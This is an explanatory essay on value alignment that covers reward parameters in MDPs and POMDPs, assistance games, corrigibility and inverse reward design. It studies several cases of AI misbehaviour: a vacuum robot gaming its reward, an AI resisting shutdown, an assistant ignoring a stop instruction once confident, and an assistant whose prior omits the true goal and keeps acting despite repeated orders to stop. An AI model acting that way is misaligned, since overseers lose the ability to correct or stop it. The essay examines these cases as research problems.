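# Modelling human reward parameters inside the environment state in value alignment

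## Decision problems, states and reward parameters

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on what people actually want. This is hard partly because people state their objectives badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

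In one family of models, the modeller represents what the person wants as a variable, the reward parameter θ (theta), and includes it in the AI's description of its situation, rather than giving the AI a finished reward function. The AI can then learn about θ much as it would learn about other parts of its situation, such as traffic, and in some models θ can also change. All of these models use the vocabulary of sequential decision problems, which AI researchers adopted largely from operations research.

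*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be used to explain most of the definitions. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The numbers for Alice below are invented for illustration.

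### The Markov decision process

Every evening the assistant looks at the situation, does something about dinner, and the evening turns out well or badly. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this with four ingredients, usually written as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment: what is in Alice's fridge, how much of her food budget is left, which restaurants are open.
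- A is the set of actions. The assistant can order a salad, order a burger, ask Alice a question or do nothing.
- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the assistant takes action a in state s. If the restaurant cancels one order in ten, ordering a salad leads to a state with a salad on the table with probability 0.9 and to a state with no dinner with probability 0.1.
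- R is the reward function. R(s, a, s′) is a number that scores the step from s to s′ by way of a. It can be negative, and nobody has to pay it out to anyone.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps that count. The AI's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, that is, the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

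If a salad order has a 0.9 probability of arriving, and is worth 5 if it arrives and 0 if it is cancelled, then ordering salad on seven evenings has an expected total value of 7 × 0.9 × 5 = 31.5.

The best policy depends on the horizon. The assistant has reason to save some of the budget on the first evening of the week but not on the last. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra note in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998) that for this reason the best rule over a finite horizon usually changes with the number of steps left. When there is no natural last step, modellers often multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

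### What belongs in the state

How much should a state include? Alice's shoe size? What she ate on Tuesday? The usual standard is the Markov property, which holds when the present state makes the past irrelevant to predicting the future:

Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, s_{t−1}, …, s₀) = Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t).

When the AI chooses actions, the condition also includes the chosen action. Kaelbling and colleagues extend the condition to reward, so that once the current state and action are given, knowing earlier states should change neither the transition probabilities nor the expected reward. A fact therefore belongs in the state if it is needed to predict what happens next or to calculate the reward for the current step.

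Alice's shoe size meets neither condition, but Tuesday's dinner may meet at least one. Suppose Alice is happy with one burger a week and regrets the second. If the state includes only the fridge, the budget and the restaurants, the reward for Thursday's burger depends on whether she has already had one that week, which the state omits. The modeller can fix this by adding the number of burgers eaten so far that week to the state. The reward is then Markov again, meaning that it depends only on the current step.

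*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) makes the same repair for an office robot that must not let mail sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. It adds the waiting time to the state, which requires more states and makes the actions clumsier to describe. The paper also points out that the Markov property belongs to a particular model, not to the system itself. If the next state depends on the last k states, one can always build an equivalent, larger model that has the property. So whether something is "part of the state" depends on what the modeller decides the model must predict and score.

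The number of states grows quickly as features are added. The office robot's state has six features: the robot's location, the tidiness of the lab, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. Together they give 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states, and a full transition table for a single action has 160,000 entries. A factored MDP instead describes the state as a list of variables X₁, …, Xₙ, an idea that *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) credits to Boutilier and others in 1995. A diagram called a dynamic Bayesian network records which variables at one step directly affect which variables at the next, so each variable needs only a small transition rule. Alice's fridge tomorrow depends on her fridge today and on what the assistant orders, but probably not on the opening hours of a restaurant the assistant didn't use. In *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013), reward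 is likewise a sum of parts that each depend on a few variables. A person's reward parameter can be another variable in the state's list.

### The reward parameter and the family R_θ

Now suppose that different people, or the same person at different times, would score the same dinner differently. Give each meal a health score and a taste score: 8 and 3 for the salad, 1 and 9 for the burger. Let θ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that Alice puts on health. For a meal that arrives, her reward is then

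R_θ = θ × health + (1 − θ) × taste.

Each value of θ determines one reward function. If θ = 0.9, the salad is worth 7.5 and the burger 1.8. If θ = 0.1, the salad is worth 3.5 and the burger 8.2. The possible values of θ form a set Θ, and the reward functions R_θ for all θ in Θ form a family.

A single weight is about the simplest form θ could take. Carroll and colleagues use θ much more broadly, for a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything in her that affects how she evaluates a step, including her beliefs and emotions. They do this because methods that learn a reward function from human behaviour pick up moods and biases along with preferences. Such methods may, for example, infer that people "prefer" clickbait because they click on it.

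This makes the distinction between s and θ somewhat unclear. If Alice turns down breakfast because she has just eaten, it seems strange to conclude that her reward function has changed, and a modeller could put "has eaten" in the world state s instead. The same goes for a false belief about what is in the burger. Carroll and colleagues lean towards keeping such things out of θ where possible, but their definition doesn't require it. Anything a learning method fails to separate from Alice's preferences ends up in her reward parameter.

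### Hidden states and beliefs

An MDP assumes that the AI always knows the current state. The assistant can check Alice's budget, but it can't observe θ directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers cases like this. It keeps S, A, T and R and adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. The AI receives observations instead of the state and uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states.

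Take just two hypotheses, θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, and suppose that θ stays fixed. The assistant starts out 60% confident in the first. It shows Alice both menus and she picks the salad. A health-minded Alice would do that 80% of the time and a taste-minded Alice 30% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observation and rescales:

- for θ = 0.9: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
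- for θ = 0.1: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The total is 0.60, so the new belief in θ = 0.9 is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue for keeping the whole distribution, and not just the most likely hypothesis, because the right action can depend on how unsure the AI is. An AI that is lost, for example, may do better to ask for directions. In the dinner example (leaving cancelled orders aside), suppose the assistant is 60% confident that Alice is health-minded. The salad then has an expected reward of 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.9 and the burger only 4.36, so an assistant that has to order immediately should order the salad. If it could find out θ first, it would order the salad for a health-minded Alice and the burger for a taste-minded one, with an expected reward of 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 8.2 = 7.78. A question that settles the matter is worth asking as long as the annoyance to Alice lowers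 the reward by less than the difference, 1.88. In a POMDP, asking is an action like any other, and ordering dinner can be informative too.

Kaelbling and colleagues also describe the belief as a sufficient statistic. If the AI has computed it properly, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve its estimate of the current state.

The same arithmetic works for hidden facts unrelated to preferences, such as whether mail is waiting. The office robot has a sensor that detects waiting mail 92% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the robot assigns a 20% probability to mail waiting and the sensor reports mail, that probability rises to about 82%.

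### Four places for θ

The simplest arrangement leaves θ outside the problem as a known constant. The programmer chooses θ = 0.9 and writes R₀.₉ into the assistant, which gives an ordinary MDP. The assistant may be unsure whether the restaurant will deliver, but it is certain about what Alice wants. If the programmer chose the wrong value, nothing Alice does will correct the error.

A modeller can instead put θ inside the problem as a fixed hidden component. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this in their assistance game, a cooperative game in which a human and an AI share one reward function whose parameter θ only the human knows. The game starts with a random draw of the pair (s₀, θ). After that, s changes and θ stays fixed, though the AI's belief about θ can change. The researchers show that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so two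 possible values of θ give twice as many hidden states as one.

In other models, θ changes over time. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward decision problem (DR-MDP), whose transition function gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next reward parameter: T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t). One can read this as a factored MDP over an augmented state (s, θ). These probabilities depend on the AI's action a_t, so what the assistant orders, or tells Alice about her cholesterol, can affect what she wants next week.

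Whether θ can change also affects what the assistant should infer. Suppose the assistant is 80% confident that θ = 0.9, and a week later Alice picks the burger. If θ is fixed, the belief falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.14), or about 0.53. If there is a 10% chance each week that Alice's θ switches to the other value, the assistant must first lower its belief to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and her choice of the burger then lowers it to about 0.45. In both models the choice may mean that Alice was less health-minded all along or that she made an untypical choice, but only in the second can it also mean that she has changed.

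The largest option is a history state (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t), which records every world state, reward parameter and action so far. It lets the reward for tonight's dinner depend on what Alice wanted on Monday, or on whether her tastes changed before or after the assistant started recommending burgers. An augmented state doesn't keep that information. The drawback of history states is that there are many more of them. Even ignoring the world state, with only two values of θ and two actions, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible histories by the seventh evening, compared with two possible values of the current θ.

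### A question of fact and a question of value

Alice's assistant may not know what her θ is now, or what it was on Monday. This is factual uncertainty. Her choices and her answers to questions are evidence about θ, and the assistant's belief reflects what it has learned from them so far.

An assistant that knows θ exactly can still be uncertain about which of Alice's evaluations should have authority. Suppose θ was 0.9 on Monday, when Alice asked the assistant to refuse unhealthy food, and is 0.1 on Friday, when she asks for a burger. Monday's reward function assigns 1.8 to the burger and 7.5 to the salad, while Friday's assigns 8.2 to the burger and 3.5 to the salad. Uncertainty about which function to use for Friday's order is normative uncertainty, and better measurements of θ would not resolve it.

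Some of the models study one question by assuming the other is already settled. In the assistance game θ never changes, so there is only one reward function to judge by, and the AI only has to find out which it is. Carroll and colleagues instead take the possible reward functions as given and ask what the AI should do when no single policy is best according to all of them, which they call normative ambiguity. An actual assistant would usually face both questions, since Friday's request might reflect a real change of mind or a bad day at work.

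Carroll and colleagues doubt that Alice has a "true reward function", one deeper preference that explains both requests, and doubt even more that anyone could learn it in practice. If it existed, the question of value would be a question of fact, and the assistant would only have to discover the answer. But inferring it from Alice's behaviour would require a correct account of how each of her inconsistent choices counts as evidence for it.

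## Assistance games: a fixed reward parameter hidden in the state

In an assistance game, Alice is a second player who knows θ and can choose her actions partly for what they will teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their version of the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from what they do, assuming they act optimally. The researchers saw two problems with building an assistant this way. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. Second, making coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than stopping to show it where the spare supplies are.

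### The game and the order of play

Formally, an assistance game is a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

- S is the set of world states and γ is the discount factor, as in an MDP.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the AI (R is for "robot").
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of the next world state, given what both players do.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The definition describes them as static, and only the human observes which one is the actual θ.
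- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter.

At the start of the game, s₀ and θ are drawn from P₀, a distribution that both players know. At each step, the human and the assistant observe the current world state and each choose an action. Both then receive the reward and see each other's actions, and T produces the next world state. θ affects the reward but doesn't appear in T, so neither player can change θ.

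The assistant's policy takes past states and actions as input, but not the rewards they earned, so the assistant can't infer θ from those rewards and has to learn it from what Alice does. Because the two share a reward, Alice has an incentive to teach and the assistant has an incentive to learn, without an added bonus for either.

### Turning two players into one

A game in which several players with different information pursue one goal is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve than ordinary POMDPs. If Alice could see only the fridge and the assistant only the budget, each would need a belief about what the other believes. Finding optimal policies for Dec-POMDPs in general is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms can take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

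Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this with a reduction based on a technique that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. An imaginary coordinator sees only what both players can see, and tells each player how to turn their private information into an action.

1. Both players see every world state and every action. The only private information is θ, which Alice learns once, at the start.
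2. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it has to give Alice a rule that covers every possibility, such as "pick the salad if θ = 0.9 and the burger if θ = 0.1". The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator just gives it an action.
3. The coordinator's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which is where the |S| × |Θ| hidden states come from. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything that each player had privately observed so far, and this record would grow at every step.
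4. When Alice acts, the coordinator knows which rule she was following, so it can update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies, and the two players can reproduce any coordinator policy by each simulating the coordinator and carrying out their own part. The best coordinator policy therefore gives the best pair of policies.

This also explains why the assistant's belief is a sufficient statistic. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP, where an optimal policy needs only the current belief. The assistant sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can compute the same belief. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant uses only the current world state and its belief about θ, while Alice uses both of these and θ itself.

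The drawback is a larger set of actions. A rule for Alice specifies one action for each θ, so the coordinator has |A_R| × |A_H|^|Θ| options at every step. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis (2021), illustrates this with a cooking game. A human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and she and a robot can each prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. The robot has four actions, but the coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 (the thesis prints 32, which seems to be a slip).

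The thesis also describes a shortcut that works because the human knows the whole hidden state. For each plan the robot might follow, the shortcut calculates the human's best reply and discards her other options, so only the robot's actions have to be searched. In a version with two ingredients and three recipes, this reduced the computing time from about 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory.

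### When the human is part of the environment

An earlier model, the hidden-goal MDP, treats the person as part of the environment rather than as a player. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) define it in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* as a POMDP in which an assistant observes a person's actions but not her goal. The goal is part of the hidden state, much like θ. The model describes how the person behaves given her goal, and she doesn't adjust her behaviour to what the assistant will infer from it. Fern and colleagues show that choosing optimal actions in this simpler problem is PSPACE-complete even when no action has a random outcome, which makes an efficient general algorithm very unlikely.

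An assistance game can be simplified in the same way if the modeller fixes the human's policy in advance. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) showed that finding the AI's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) calls this POMDP an assistance POMDP. The AI can still learn about θ, ask questions and hedge, but the human can't decide to teach the AI.

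The cooking game shows what this leaves out. A sandwich takes two pieces of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes. If the human cooks as though she were alone, she may start with bread for either dish, and the robot learns little. In Hadfield-Menell's simulations, which varied the number of recipes, a robot paired with such a human failed to complete the right recipe up to half the time. In the optimal solution to the full game, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich. Pairs using this solution in the simulations prepared the right dish every time.

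### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve by hand, in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The human acts once and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

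The robot will learn nothing more after that, so it should act as if θ were m, the mean of its belief. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 90m. Fifty of each is the best choice when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose that the human gives an expert demonstration, which means that she makes whatever is worth most to her immediately. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. From two staples the robot can infer only that θ is between 0 and 1/2. The mean is 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. Together they make 92 of whichever item she prefers, worth 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ). The average value of max(θ, 1 − θ) is 3/4, so the expected total is

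92 × 3/4 = 69.

A human with θ = 0.49 can do better. If she makes two staples, the total reward is 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total reward of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

In general, she is choosing between totals of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The switching points are

- 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446
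- 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554

and between them she should make one of each. These are the thresholds that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report. The robot's replies are still the best ones. Two staples now imply a mean of about 0.22, and one of each implies a mean of 1/2.

The paper doesn't give the expected total, but it follows by integrating over θ. The two outer ranges contribute equally, and the middle range has width 10/92:

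2 × ∫₀^{41/92} 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 ≈ 69.27.

The exact figure is 6373/92. Teaching adds only 25/92, or about 0.4%, to the expected total, but there was little more to gain, since the total would have been about 69.28 if the robot had known θ from the start.

The gain can be much larger when there is more to teach. In a simulated navigation task, the human steers a robot around a grid, and the robot then acts alone from a random location. An expert demonstration heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A demonstration designed for teaching also visits other areas of high reward. According to Hadfield-Menell, teaching demonstrations lowered the average regret (the reward lost by not knowing θ) from 11.3 to 0.2 with three reward features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. An algorithm played the human in these tests, and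 its teaching worked best when the robot expected roughly sensible behaviour. A robot that expects perfection has trouble telling apart reward functions with the same optimal path.

The human can teach the robot only if both interpret the human's actions in the same way. The thesis points out that a game can have several optimal pairs of policies, and that the robot may draw opposite conclusions from the same action under different pairs. Either pair would work if both players knew which one they were using. The reduction to a coordinator assumes that they do, as if someone could program the human as well as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming the human is impossible in practice.

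### Why uncertainty can make an AI defer

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) follows Soares and colleagues in defining a corrigible AI as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The standard example is letting people switch it off. An AI that is certain of its goal may have reason to resist being switched off, since it usually can't achieve the goal afterward. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists uncertainty about reward, as in CIRL, among three approaches to this problem. The other two are to adjust the reward so that the AI is indifferent to shutdown, and to build an AI that acts as if shutdown will never happen.

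The argument from uncertainty is that an instruction to stop is evidence about θ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Alice's assistant is about to sign her up for a year of salad deliveries. The deliveries are worth 10 if θ = 0.9 and −20 if θ = 0.1, and cancelling is worth 0. The assistant is 80% confident that θ = 0.9. If it goes ahead whatever Alice says, the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it lets her stop it, and she does so exactly when the deliveries would be bad for her, the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the assistant does better by its own objective when it lets her decide.

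This advantage shrinks as the assistant grows more confident and disappears once the assistant is completely certain. If Alice makes mistakes, the advantage disappears sooner. Suppose she gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time, and let p be the probability that θ = 0.9. Ignoring her is worth 30p − 20 and obeying her is worth 11p − 2, so the assistant should ignore her once p is above 18/19, or about 95%.

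That isn't obviously a flaw, because if the assistant's probabilities are right, Alice is better off on average when it overrides her in such cases. Hadfield-Menell shows in a model of order-following that a robot can improve on a person's performance only by sometimes departing from her orders. But the argument depends heavily on the probabilities being right.

### A θ that the prior leaves out

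Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, criticises this dependence. A shutdown instruction gives the AI a reason to stop only if, according to the AI's model, the instruction carries information about which actions are valuable. Carey presents scenarios in which programming errors in the parameterised reward function break that connection and remove the AI's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

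This goes wrong most clearly when the prior gives the true θ a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Suppose Alice wants to cancel the deliveries because she has started cooking with her daughter in the evenings, but the assistant's model covers only health and taste, and the deliveries have a positive value under every θ it considers possible. Their expected value is then positive under any belief about θ, because an average of positive numbers is positive. Even if Alice repeatedly tells the assistant to stop, it will revise its estimate of how much she cares about her health but keep ordering salad.

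If the prior is merely too narrow, it helps to make Θ larger and give some probability to every reward function that Alice might have. But someone has to choose a family of reward functions that can represent cooking with a daughter, and a very small prior probability can take a lot of evidence to overcome.

Hadfield-Menell largely concedes the point in his thesis. In his model of order-following, a robot whose own model omits something the person cares about keeps taking occasional suboptimal actions indefinitely. For the related problem of AI systems that optimise an incomplete objective, he proposes letting people update the AI's incentives as circumstances change and limiting its impact on the world.

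Carey would prefer a guarantee that needs fewer correct assumptions. For example, shutdown might depend on one small verified module, so that it would work even if the prior and the reward function were wrong. He also describes difficulties with simple ways to get such a guarantee. None of these replies lets an AI learn a θ that its prior excludes. Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer only on questions that its model leaves open.

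### Solving larger games

Most earlier studies of assistance games used about ten or fewer possible values of θ. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a human and an AI assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell can hold one of ten block types, counting air. θ is the design of the finished house, which only the human can see. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

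The researchers trained the assistant with a fixed model of the human, which made the problem an assistance POMDP. They began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Early in training, an assistant usually places the wrong block, and with PPO the assistant mostly learned to place none. The best of several tuned versions, which earned reward only for its own blocks, built about 7% of the house. The researchers warn that this reward scheme could be dangerous, since the assistant might try to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

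Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules and who wins. An assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor how many points a block will earn. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

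- which actions look promising
- how much reward is likely to follow from the current situation
- what the human will probably do next
- how likely each block type is in each cell of the finished house

The search uses the last output as an approximate belief about θ to estimate the reward for each simulated move. Working alone, the researchers' first human model completed 71% of the house with 200 block actions. Together, the human model and AssistanceZero completed 80%. The human model took 158 block actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

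These results depend on the human model, so the researchers compared eight models. Those that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players' actions badly and built much too fast. Those that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a hybrid that plans ahead while staying close to the imitated behaviour.

They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that first learned to predict human actions and then to imitate an expert helper, roughly as developers begin training a chatbot. That assistant saved the human model about 4 actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

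In a study, sixteen people also built the same house four times after a practice round: once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the imitation-trained assistant and once with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since after a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others like them.

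So a huge Θ doesn't by itself make an assistance game intractable. But the researchers gave every participant a blueprint to work from. The game doesn't allow for a player changing her mind about the house halfway through, and a blueprint can't express a player's wish to build the roof herself.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (July 2026) look instead for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks, with the human moving first. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

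Suppose that she wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top would be no better, since the robot would then add one at the side. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below 1/3 for the wide shape, she has no move that prevents the tall one. The robot is incorrigible in this situation even though its prior includes her true goal.

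The proposed method adds one more round of reasoning. The robot imagines a human who anticipates how this simpler robot, which occasionally errs, would respond. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that rules out the wide shape and makes an error less likely. A block at the side must then mean that she wants the wide shape, so the robot completes it. Each placement is also a correct step towards the shape she wants, so she can signal her goal without extra effort.

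Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has its own signalling actions, none of which sacrifices any reward. They prove that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies for these games. The computing time grows only in proportion to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|.

The condition is demanding because, if every goal needs its own action, there can't be more goals than human actions. The Minecraft game has 10⁴⁰⁰ goals but only a little over 20,000 actions, most of them unavailable at any given moment. The method also depends on how people behave. Someone who wants the tall shape and starts at the side without meaning it as a signal will see the robot add a second block there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by arguing that their robot gives people more control over the outcome however accurate its model of them is. That is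 true for someone who learns the convention, but Hadfield-Menell's warning applies to anyone who doesn't. He found that, in a related game, strategies based on signalling can perform arbitrarily badly when the human and the robot use different codes.

### One θ that never changes

In an assistance game, the assistant can learn which member of Θ is Alice's actual θ. Enough evidence will identify it if the prior includes her θ, the model of her behaviour is accurate, and different values of θ would lead her to act differently. The evidence can include more than her actions. Inverse reward design, for example, uses the reward function that a designer wrote down.

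This assumes a single θ. An optimal pair of policies maximises expected reward, which is calculated by scoring the whole course of play with one reward function. If Alice's reward functions on Monday and Friday score the same week of dinners differently, "the optimal pair" is undefined until someone decides which function to use.

The other premise is that θ doesn't change. In the earlier menu example, the assistant starts out 60% confident that Alice is health-minded. After she eats ten salads and ten burgers over twenty evenings, its confidence is about 9%, whether she alternated between them or ate all the salads first. The order makes no difference because each salad multiplies the odds by one fixed number and each burger by another. But most people would suspect that in the second case she had changed her mind. No single value of θ can describe that change, so the modeller has to let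 θ vary over time to represent it.

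## Inverse reward design: a written reward as evidence of the intended one

Inverse reward design (IRD) also treats θ as fixed and hidden, but the evidence about θ is a reward function that a designer wrote for the AI. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the AI treat this function as an observation, instead of taking it as the definition of its task as it normally would. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about what she wants in those situations but weak evidence about others.

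"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt, and tests it on those. After deployment, it encounters lava. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value because she never thought about it, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

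### Reward design and its inverse

The function that the designer writes is the proxy reward, and the one she has in mind is the intended reward. Singh and colleagues defined the problem of getting from the second to the first in 2010. A reward design problem consists of:

- the intended reward R_θ, which the designer knows at least implicitly
- a training environment M̃, which is an MDP without a reward function
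- a set of proxy rewards that she could write, each with its own parameter θ̃
- a model of the agent, π(ξ | θ̃, M̃), which gives the probability that the AI follows the trajectory ξ (a whole sequence of states and actions) if its reward parameter is θ̃

The designer tries to choose θ̃ so that the AI's behaviour in M̃ scores well under R_θ. Singh and colleagues studied AI systems with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a reward function other than the intended one. In IRD, the designer has limited abilities, and the proxy differs from the intended reward because she makes mistakes.

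In the inverse problem, the AI is given the proxy, the training environment and the model of the agent. It has to infer θ from them, starting with a prior over the reward functions that the designer might have intended.

### The posterior over intended rewards

IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the intended reward. Let V(θ̃; θ) be the expected total of R_θ when the AI acts on θ̃ in M̃. The probability that she writes θ̃ is then

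P(θ̃ | θ, M̃) = exp(β V(θ̃; θ)) / Z(θ).

The number β measures how good she is at reward design. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows, she almost always picks one of the best. The normalising constant Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β V) over every proxy she could have written (an integral if they form a continuum), and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

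P(θ | θ̃, M̃) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β V(θ̃; θ)) / Z(θ).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards, where θ is a list of weights on features such as the number of grass cells crossed. V(θ̃; θ) is then θ multiplied by the average feature counts of the behaviour that θ̃ produces. The proxy affects the posterior only through that behaviour, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training are the same evidence.

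Z(θ) has to be kept because it depends on θ. Without it, a θ that gives a high score to everything would look probable whatever proxy the designer wrote. Dividing by Z(θ) corrects for how well she could have done with other proxies.

Z(θ) is also the hard part to compute, because the AI has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would behave under each proxy, and the set of possible proxies is usually very large or infinite. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. The researchers tried two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies, plus the candidate θ itself. (The 2017 paper prints this sum with an exponential missing, which Hadfield-Menell restores in his thesis.) The second sums over possible trajectories. It amounts to working out what the AI would do in training under the proxy, then running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the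 designer had demonstrated this behaviour β times.

### A terrain missing from training

A small example with invented numbers shows what the posterior can and can't determine. The robot loses 1 point for each dirt cell it crosses. In training, it can reach the target over four cells of dirt or two cells of grass. The engineer may want the penalty per cell to be 1 or 3 for grass and 0 or 10 for lava, and the robot's prior gives the four combinations equal probability. She can write any of the four as her proxy, and she writes a penalty of 3 for grass and 0 for lava. Let β = 1, and suppose that she expects the robot always to take the best route under the proxy it is given.

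Her proxy leads the robot over the dirt, which gives a reward of −4 under all four hypotheses. The term exp(β V) is therefore e⁻⁴ for each hypothesis, so their likelihoods can differ only through Z(θ). Two of the four proxies lead to the dirt route and two to the grass route.

- If grass should cost 3, the grass route costs 6, and the probability that she writes this proxy is e⁻⁴ / (2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.44.
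- If grass should cost 1, the grass route costs 2, and the probability is e⁻⁴ / (2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻²) ≈ 0.06.

The robot now assigns 88% probability to a grass penalty of 3. But no training route crosses lava, so the lava penalty doesn't appear in the calculation, and the robot still considers 0 and 10 equally likely.

The result would be the same if she had given lava a penalty of 10, since the robot would still cross the dirt under that proxy. This seems to waste information. A designer who gives a large penalty to a terrain that isn't on her test map probably means it, but under IRD's model she has no reason to include that penalty.

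After deployment, the robot can cross two cells of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over eight cells of dirt.

| Route | Score if lava costs 0 | Score if lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −2 | −12 | −7 | −12 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

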